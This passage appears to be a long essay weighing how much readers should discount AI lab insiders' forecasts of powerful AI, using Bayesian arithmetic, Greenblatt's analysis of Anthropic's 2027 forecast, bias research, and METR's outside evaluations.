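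Christiano has made both kinds of claim at different times. Astral Codex Ten reports that after leaving OpenAI in 2021, he put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at one in two. That estimate doesn't depend on a date and would be just as alarming if human-level AI arrived in 2070. In autumn 2026, speaking in a personal capacity, he said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Someone who distrusts OpenAI's board members about the speed of AI progress could set the second statement aside and still take the first seriously.

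Suppose an insider thinks superhuman AI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 15% chance of causing extinction if it does (both figures are invented). Her estimate for extinction within ten years is then 12%. A reader who thinks incentives have doubled her first figure, but accepts the second, should lower the 80% to 40%, which brings the estimate down to 6%. He would need a separate argument to halve the 15% as well, which would bring it down to 3%.

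That argument might support the opposite conclusion. People on safety teams have jobs because their employers think AI could be dangerous, which is a reason to suspect them of overstating the risk. Their employers, however, have a motive to understate it, because they have customers and regulators to reassure. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of downplaying the power of what they are building in the same month that Burry accused them of exaggerating it.

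### Giving up the shares

Some insiders have risked or given up money to issue warnings. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic.

These acts are strong evidence of sincerity but very weak evidence that the warnings are correct. People have given away their savings because they wrongly expected the world to end on a certain date.

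The size of the sacrifice is also a poor measure of how confident someone is. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. If he expects that to happen before he could spend the money, $2 million in shares is worth only about $400,000 to him. Giving up the shares was therefore easier for him than for someone who expected to retire on them. This doesn't count against his sincerity, because only someone who believed in the danger would discount the shares this way.

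Leaving also brings rewards. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at anti-AI lobby groups, and adds that these don't invalidate the warnings. Kokotajlo no longer has a financial reason to please OpenAI, but his organisation is best known for *AI 2027*, and he would look foolish if 2027 passed quietly. In November he wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". "After all" suggests that he had moved away from that date, which someone who cared only about his reputation would have been slow to do.

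If owning lab shares kept people frightened, you would expect their fear to ease after they left. Kokotajlo and Coxon are still frightened, but they left because of that fear, so their cases are a poor test. Following staff who left for unrelated reasons, such as to care for a parent or because the company closed their team, would be more informative.

Staying at a lab doesn't show that someone is unworried. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish, who shares the concern, left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Alexander says that dozens of people have left companies to raise the alarm. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many equally worried colleagues stayed.

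### The sceptics have interests too

Some of the industry's most powerful people reject the warnings, or at least what Amodei wants to do about them. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, have both pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Nvidia's customers would presumably buy fewer chips during one. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If a financial interest is a reason to ignore Amodei, it is also a reason to ignore these three.

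Burry's financial interest could push him either way. An investor who has bet against AI shares gains if the public decides that the warnings are advertising, because the products then look less impressive. He also gains if governments take the warnings seriously enough to impose a pause. So if Burry had spent September warning that AI was about to kill everyone, a suspicious reader could have attributed that to his bet too.

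The table extends this exercise to other groups.

| Who is speaking | Why they might say AI is very dangerous | Why they might say it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| A company ahead of its rivals | It advertises the product's power, and regulation may burden rivals more | It avoids hearings, pauses and nervous customers |
| A company behind its rivals | A slowdown for the leaders gives it time to catch up | New rules would make catching up more expensive |
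| A former lab employee | Interviews, book deals and jobs with campaign groups | It keeps open the chance of returning to the industry |
| An academic | Governments and journalists want advice about dangerous technology | Colleagues respect people who resist hype, and other problems get more attention |
| An investor betting against AI | Fear of regulation lowers share prices | The technology looks less powerful, so the shares look overpriced |

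You can name a self-interested motive for any view an insider or critic holds without knowing anything about AI or checking whether anyone has ever acted on that motive. If you would find such a motive whatever a person said, finding one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change your view at all.

Critics have suspected AI companies of a sales motive both when they might be about to sell shares and when one of them decided to wait. Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, because the current focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment". Burry took the delay as part of the sales pitch, since it strengthens the impression that the technology requires extraordinary precautions. In the same season, Jones wondered whether each new catastrophe meant that a share sale "lurks around the corner".

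A motive becomes evidence when someone shows that it affects people's judgements. The studies of stock analysts did this by comparing analysts who had a conflict of interest with others who didn't. One could similarly compare the forecasts of academics whose grants depend on AI being important with the forecasts of academics whose grants don't. The same standard applies to critics such as Jones. In October he wrote that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. A month later METR attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. That finding falls well short of a system that improves itself without people, so a careful sceptic could remain unconvinced. But if a critic would write the same thing regardless of what METR found, his scepticism would be no more informative than the enthusiasm he criticises.

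### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Alexander had a version of this argument seven years earlier, when the labs were much smaller. Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" argued that political and financial pressures were pushing people towards short timelines. Projects that promise quick results attract money, she wrote. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project received €1.3 billion from the EU, and many people already considered it a failure by 2013. Japan had spent $400 million on its Fifth Generation computer project, which also fell far short. Taylor added that AI researchers had treated critics such as Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s, and later Gary Marcus, the way a group treats whistleblowers.

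Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, for about the reasons she gave. But he pointed out that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for non-profits, and that a bad argument for a view doesn't make the opposite view true. His main complaint was that she could have written an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines, Democrats, Republicans, or almost anything else. She hadn't asked whether similar pressures acted on the other side, or which side's were stronger.

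Taylor denied that she could have written an equally compelling essay for the other side. She agreed that there was also pressure towards mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, and said it could be modeled too. She thought many things were scams and had written about this one because it seemed important. She also denied arguing that AI must be far off because businesses said it was near.

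Her answer is reasonable, since nobody has to write about every bias at once. But other commenters soon described biases in the opposite direction. One said that long timelines were the respectable view among researchers, many of whom remembered earlier collapses in AI funding and feared that hype would cause another. The commenter linked to statements by well-known researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis, that AGI was a long way off. In 2018 Hassabis already had DeepMind to run and promote, yet he said that AGI was nowhere close. In 2026 he said it was two to three years away. His incentives may have grown in between, but having a lab to promote did not always lead him to say that AGI was near.

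Taylor had also acknowledged that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for short timelines had merit. Her suspicion of the people with short timelines therefore wasn't independent of her belief that they were wrong, and Vavova's and Christensen's principles require that independence. A reader who found the technical arguments stronger than Taylor did had less reason to accept her account of why people believed them.

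About six years later, one of the commenters returned to the discussion and admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. The commenter wrote that AI's boosters had been right about where AI was heading, "whatever their incentives". But the commenter didn't say that AGI had arrived, and complained that the boosters had made bad arguments along the way.

Taylor may have described the incentives correctly in every detail. Companies did gain from optimistic forecasts in 2019, and AI then improved faster than many of the sceptics expected. Her essay gave readers a reason to put less weight on a forecast that AI was coming soon, but not to think AI was *further* off than they had believed before hearing the forecast.

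Alexander's objection from 2019 also applies to his own side. He helped to write *AI 2027*, so his reputation depends partly on whether people take fast and dangerous AI seriously, and he can use his critics' motives to dismiss their views as easily as they use Amodei's to dismiss his. Both sides can avoid this problem by saying in advance what each explanation rules out. If the warnings are advertising, the companies should tone them down when they start to reduce sales. If the warnings are meant to bring about regulation that hurts rivals, the companies should lose interest when a bill would restrict them most. If the warnings come from what staff have seen in tests, staff with access to the tests should be more worried than colleagues in the same company, with the same shares, who don't have it.

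### Seeing bias in other people

One reason these arguments go nowhere is what psychologists call the bias blind spot. In a 2002 paper of that name, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how this tendency could have affected them, and still insisted that their ratings were accurate. In another study, participants thought their peers' self-serving explanations of a test result were biased, but not their own similar ones.

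Pronin and Matthew Kugler later traced part of the effect to the evidence people use. People check themselves for bias by looking inward for a biased intention, which they usually don't find, but they judge others by their behaviour. This fairly describes the 2026 dispute. An engineer at Anthropic looks inward and finds real fear. Burry can't see that fear and looks instead at what her company stands to gain, so each thinks the other is ignoring the obvious.

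Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people with greater cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. They also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers Palisade interviewed, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Given West and colleagues' findings, her awareness of this possible bias is no reason to correct less for her salary.

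## How much weight should a lab forecast get?

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for the AI Action Plan. In a summary on its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This forecast is a good example because it has a definition, its date has nearly arrived, and a critic has examined it in detail.

### What Anthropic forecast

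Anthropic used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. These systems could use every interface available to a person working at a computer, and could control laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools through digital connections. They could also work alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed.

Anthropic's stated confidence varied from one statement to the next. In its formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Amodei had been more confident at Davos, where, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he said that by 2026 or 2027 "we will have" systems better than almost all humans at almost all things.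 But in the 2024 essay that Anthropic cited for its date, he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

The weaker wordings are easier to defend, but they give a reader less reason to change their estimate. A company that takes AI seriously might write "could emerge" in almost any circumstances. Suppose the probability that it writes this is 0.9 if powerful AI will arrive by the forecast date and 0.7 if it won't (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, which raises a reader's probability of arrival by that date from 20% to only 24%.

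Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis of the forecast in November 2025, read it as a probability of about 50%. He also turned the definition of powerful AI into abilities that an observer could check. Powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research and development without human help, the remote part of scientific research at any one company in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will count the forecast as false.

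He relied partly on a passage in Amodei's essay about running millions of copies of a system at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic left that passage out of its March 2025 definition, so the company could reasonably ask for an easier test.

Amodei's date seems to have moved since then. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) said powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which points to some time between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In March 2025 he had put powerful AI a little under two years away, and fifteen months later he still put it one or two years away. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. That request makes sense only if AI couldn't yet improve itself without people, so powerful AI hadn't arrived by Greenblatt's standard.

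The forecast may still turn out to be wrong by less than a year. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The date could also slip because companies choose to go slower. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Such a delay would be weak evidence of how well Anthropic had judged the technology.

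### Can outsiders check the reasons?

Anthropic gave only brief reasons for its forecast, citing current research trajectories and two new products, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the programming tool Claude Code. Outsiders could try both products, so a reader who had already taken them into account shouldn't revise their view again because Anthropic mentioned them.

Greenblatt had to construct most of the argument himself. He assumed that Anthropic expected AI to speed up its own development. He then compressed the timetable of *AI 2027* so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. On this timetable, research engineers would be almost 3 times as fast by June 2026, and AI would usually complete tasks that take an engineer two weeks. By September 2026, engineers would be 5 times as fast, and AI would usually complete tasks that take many months. By December, AI would do virtually all research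 engineering.

He thought the forecast was far too fast and gave it a 6% chance. METR's trend implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time, and he expected it to do worse on ordinary work inside a lab. He also thought powerful AI could come one to four years after AI that does all the engineering.

Greenblatt considered several ways he could be wrong, including a research breakthrough, though he thinks breakthroughs big enough to break the trend happen about once a decade. He was more sympathetic to the simpler objection that the trend he was extrapolating had a very short history, since AI could barely do this kind of work eighteen months earlier.

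His 6% already includes some weight for the views of Amodei and others with very short timelines. A reader who adopts it and then moves towards Anthropic's forecast would count that forecast twice.

### What did insiders know?

Anthropic's private evidence on whether AI can do AI research was limited and consisted mostly of staff opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge what the model could do. It concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. About a year before the forecast date, then, this evidence gave little support to a forecast of early 2027.

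The evidence from later in 2026 is better for Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, a speed-up of 90%, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of that. On those figures, AI was making progress about 72% faster. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only around 70%, which suggests that AI was helping Anthropic about as much as a tenfold speed-up of its engineers would have. Greenblatt had given a speed-up of more than tenfold by the end of 2026 about a 15% chance. The comparison is rough, because METR's 80% is a guess and AI may help with more than engineering.

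OpenAI's figures fit the fast timetable much less well. In October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under the timetable, AI would by then usually complete many months of engineering work.

Amodei says AI began to advance drastically faster around the summer of 2026. Anthropic may have foreseen this in March 2025, but it couldn't have observed it yet.

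### Why people heard this forecast, and what Anthropic wanted

Greenblatt knew of no other AI company with an official AGI timeline. If companies are more likely to publish a striking date than a dull one, the dates the public hears will be too early even if the forecasters are honest. Suppose five companies make unbiased estimates that typically miss by 3 years, and only the company with the earliest date publishes it. That date will be about 3.5 years too early on average.

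Amodei also expected superhuman AI long before he ran a company. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan* relays a New York Times report that in 2007 he told a friend the Singularity, when AI surpasses the human brain, would arrive by 2040. If the friend remembers correctly, his shares can't explain why he came to expect such AI. They might help explain why he now gives a date more than a decade earlier, but 18 years of progress might too.

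Anthropic stood to gain from forecasting an early date. In the same submission, it asked for tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and wider use of AI throughout the federal government. These requests sound more urgent if powerful AI is two years away. But a company that sincerely believed its forecast would probably have asked for much the same things.

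The company's financial interest has grown since then. The Standard's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* reported that it could be worth $2 trillion when it listed its shares, and by December it had gone public, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In June, as the listing approached, Amodei moved his forecast date further off. You would expect the opposite if he were choosing the date to help sell shares, so this counts against the simplest version of the incentive story, though lawyers may also discourage precise dates when a company is preparing to list.

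### Which past forecasts are relevant?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. On shorter-term questions, Amodei's forecast for AI-written code at his own company was too early, and progress was faster than the METR trend Greenblatt used.

Other people have also underestimated recent progress. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the end of 2025 on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 62%, and the best actual score was 82%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert said in spring 2026 that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. A model reached 3.1 hours that May. Even if that task length doubled only every seven months, it would pass eight hours early in 2027.

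These misses are better evidence about progress on tests than about when AI could replace a whole research team.

Anthropic's forecast will be a useful test. Greenblatt gives a 6% chance that powerful AI arrives by July 2027, and he reads Anthropic as giving 50%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the likelihood ratio will be about 1.9 in Greenblatt's favour, and if it has, the ratio will be about 8 in Anthropic's favour.

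### From 20% to 43%

Suppose a reader in March 2025 gave a 20% chance to powerful AI by the end of June 2027. This figure is only for illustration and is much higher than Greenblatt's. If Anthropic had also started at 20% and its private evidence had raised its estimate to 50%, that evidence would have a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who trusted Anthropic completely would then raise their own estimate to 50%.

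She has reasons to trust it less. In the earlier example where half of insiders would say "soon" whatever the facts, the ratio fell from 4 to 1.5. With a ratio of 1.5, she reaches 27%. Now suppose an independent group measures the pace of AI progress and gets a result that is twice as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false. Her odds become 0.25 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.75, a probability of 43%.

| Likelihood ratio she gives the forecast | After the forecast | After the forecast and the measurement |
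|---|---|---|
| 4 (no discount) | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 43% |
| 1 (she ignores it) | 20% | 33% |

When she has only the forecast, her estimate can fall anywhere between 20% and 50%, depending on how much she discounts it. But once she has cut the ratio to 1.5, ignoring the forecast altogether would hardly change her estimate. The measurement raises her estimate more than the discounted forecast does.

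The measurement needs to be independent of the forecast. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is partly independent, because it is based on model scores rather than staff opinions, but Anthropic supplied much of the data.

No study has measured the discount for AI labs. The nearest evidence comes from stock analysts, drug trials and debaters, whose situations differ from a lab's in many ways. A reader can still account for her uncertainty about the discount. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that Anthropic reports honestly and that it would publish the same forecast whatever the facts. The arithmetic is the same as when half of insiders always say "soon", so the ratio is again 1.5. Averaging the ratios for the two cases, 4 and 1, gives 2.5, which is too high because a false forecast is much more likely to come from a company that would have published it anyway.

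If the reader first took the forecast at face value and then learned about Anthropic's motives, her estimate would fall from 50% to 27%. She would only be taking back part of her earlier increase, though the drop can feel like evidence against powerful AI. If she discounted the forecast completely, she would return to 20%. To reach 6%, she would need reasons about the technology, like Greenblatt's, or the fact that most of the forecast period has passed without powerful AI appearing.

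### Subtracting the same gap twice

Suppose lab staff expect human-level AI in 2030 on average, and outsiders expect it in 2040. A critic says that people who expected AI soon were more likely to join labs, so he adds ten years to the staff's date. He adds another ten because the staff own shares. His adjusted date is 2050, which is later than either group expects.

Selection, incentives and exposure together explain a gap of ten years. If selection explains six of those years, everything else can explain at most four, unless something such as seeing training runs fail has made insiders more cautious. Adding even ten years back to the insiders' forecast assumes that they learned nothing from what they saw.

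People can make the same mistake with likelihood ratios. If a lab's past forecasts showed that its reports had a ratio of 1.5, that figure would already reflect the effects of staff shareholdings, hiring and everything else that made the forecasts wrong. Lowering the ratio because staff own shares would count the effect of the shares twice. Two corrections are justified if someone has measured them separately, for example by comparing staff who held the same views when they joined but received different amounts of shares.

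### 533 colleagues

*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces a list of 1,134 people at AI companies who had signed a public statement of the same name by 28 July. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic. Signing a statement is different from giving a forecast, but suppose ten of the 533 told a reader to expect powerful AI by early 2027. If she started at 20% and multiplied her odds by 1.5 for each one, she would end at 94%.

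But if all ten are relying on the same internal test, she should stay at 27%.

Most cases fall between fully independent reports and mere repetition. If forecasters' errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors in colleagues' forecasts have a correlation of 0.3, ten colleagues provide as much information as 2.7 independent forecasters, and all 533 provide only as much as 3.3. Colleagues read the same internal reports, and they may have chosen the company for similar reasons. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice.

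A shared bias can make ten reports weaker evidence than one. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone at the company would say "early 2027" whatever the facts, and that otherwise each person answers honestly and independently, as in the earlier examples. One report raises her estimate from 20% to 27%, but ten identical reports raise it only to 22%. Ten honest people would all say "early 2027" only 11% of the time even if it were true, so if all ten say it, they were probably bound to. If two of the ten had said "later", she could have ruled out the shared bias, and the other eight reports would have been strong evidence.

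Greenblatt didn't know of anyone else at Anthropic with timelines as short as those of Amodei and Jack Clark, another co-founder, though he thought many of their colleagues expected powerful AI only somewhat later. So the official forecast may have had only two supporters he could name. But the range of views also suggests that staff don't simply repeat the official date.

### Measuring the discount

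An anonymous survey could show whether staff privately expect something different from what their companies announce. AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect employees in AI, is running an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To keep out impostors, it includes questions that only insiders could answer. The other questions cover staff's concerns and what stops them from speaking up, so the survey won't measure their timelines. A similar one could.

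Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about productivity. METR notes that two of these surveys had fewer than 20 respondents and a later Slack poll had 130. METR recommends surveying more people, asking more precise questions and asking managers, who may judge their staff's gains more accurately than the staff do.

Anonymity removes the reason to lie, but people will still report sincere wishful thinking. METR's survey shows one way to look for that. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed on at least two measures that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR also wants to survey the same people again. In spring 2026, the median respondent expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, so METR could compare that forecast with what people report then.

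Recording people's forecasts before they join a lab and after they leave would do more to separate the effects of selection, exposure and incentives. If selection matters, recruits' forecasts would already differ from other people's on the day they were hired. A later change could come from exposure or incentives, but people who leave and sell their shares lose the incentive and keep the knowledge. If Ruth's forecast moved from 2030 to 2027 at the lab and back to 2029 after she sold her shares, we would suspect that the shares had caused two years of the three-year shift. One person's changes could easily be chance, so a study would need hundreds of people, including some who had turned down a lab's offer. Nobody seems to have done one. Amodei's remark from 2007 is the kind of record it would need, but it comes from a friend's memory.

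Scoring a lab's internal forecasts is the most direct way to measure the discount. Suppose a lab made predictions about 40 milestones and reached 20 of them on time. If it had predicted "on time" for 16 of those 20 and for 8 of the 20 it missed, an "on time" forecast from the lab would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. The 95% confidence interval would still be wide, from about 1.1 to 3.6. A reader who had given a milestone a 20% chance of being reached on time could therefore move to anywhere between 22% and 47% after seeing the lab's "on time" forecast. The lab would also have to fix the list of milestones in advance, so that it couldn't choose easy ones.

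Google's prediction markets show that a company can collect forecasts like these, but no AI lab seems to have published a scored set. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher is hard to score because it has no stated probability. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said when announcing its goals that "we absolutely may be quite wrong" about the dates.

Outside evaluators with access can examine the private evidence themselves, so readers depend less on the company's word. Of the four methods, only this one is already under way inside a lab on any scale. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate.

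According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them, and a reader who relies on METR also has to consider its staff's biases. But METR doesn't gain when Anthropic's shares rise, so the discount for incentives should be smaller than for the lab's own claims.

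These evaluators' job is to assess risks, and they are not required to collect forecasts. But METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An interviewer could ask each person when they expect powerful AI, and what they expected before they joined.
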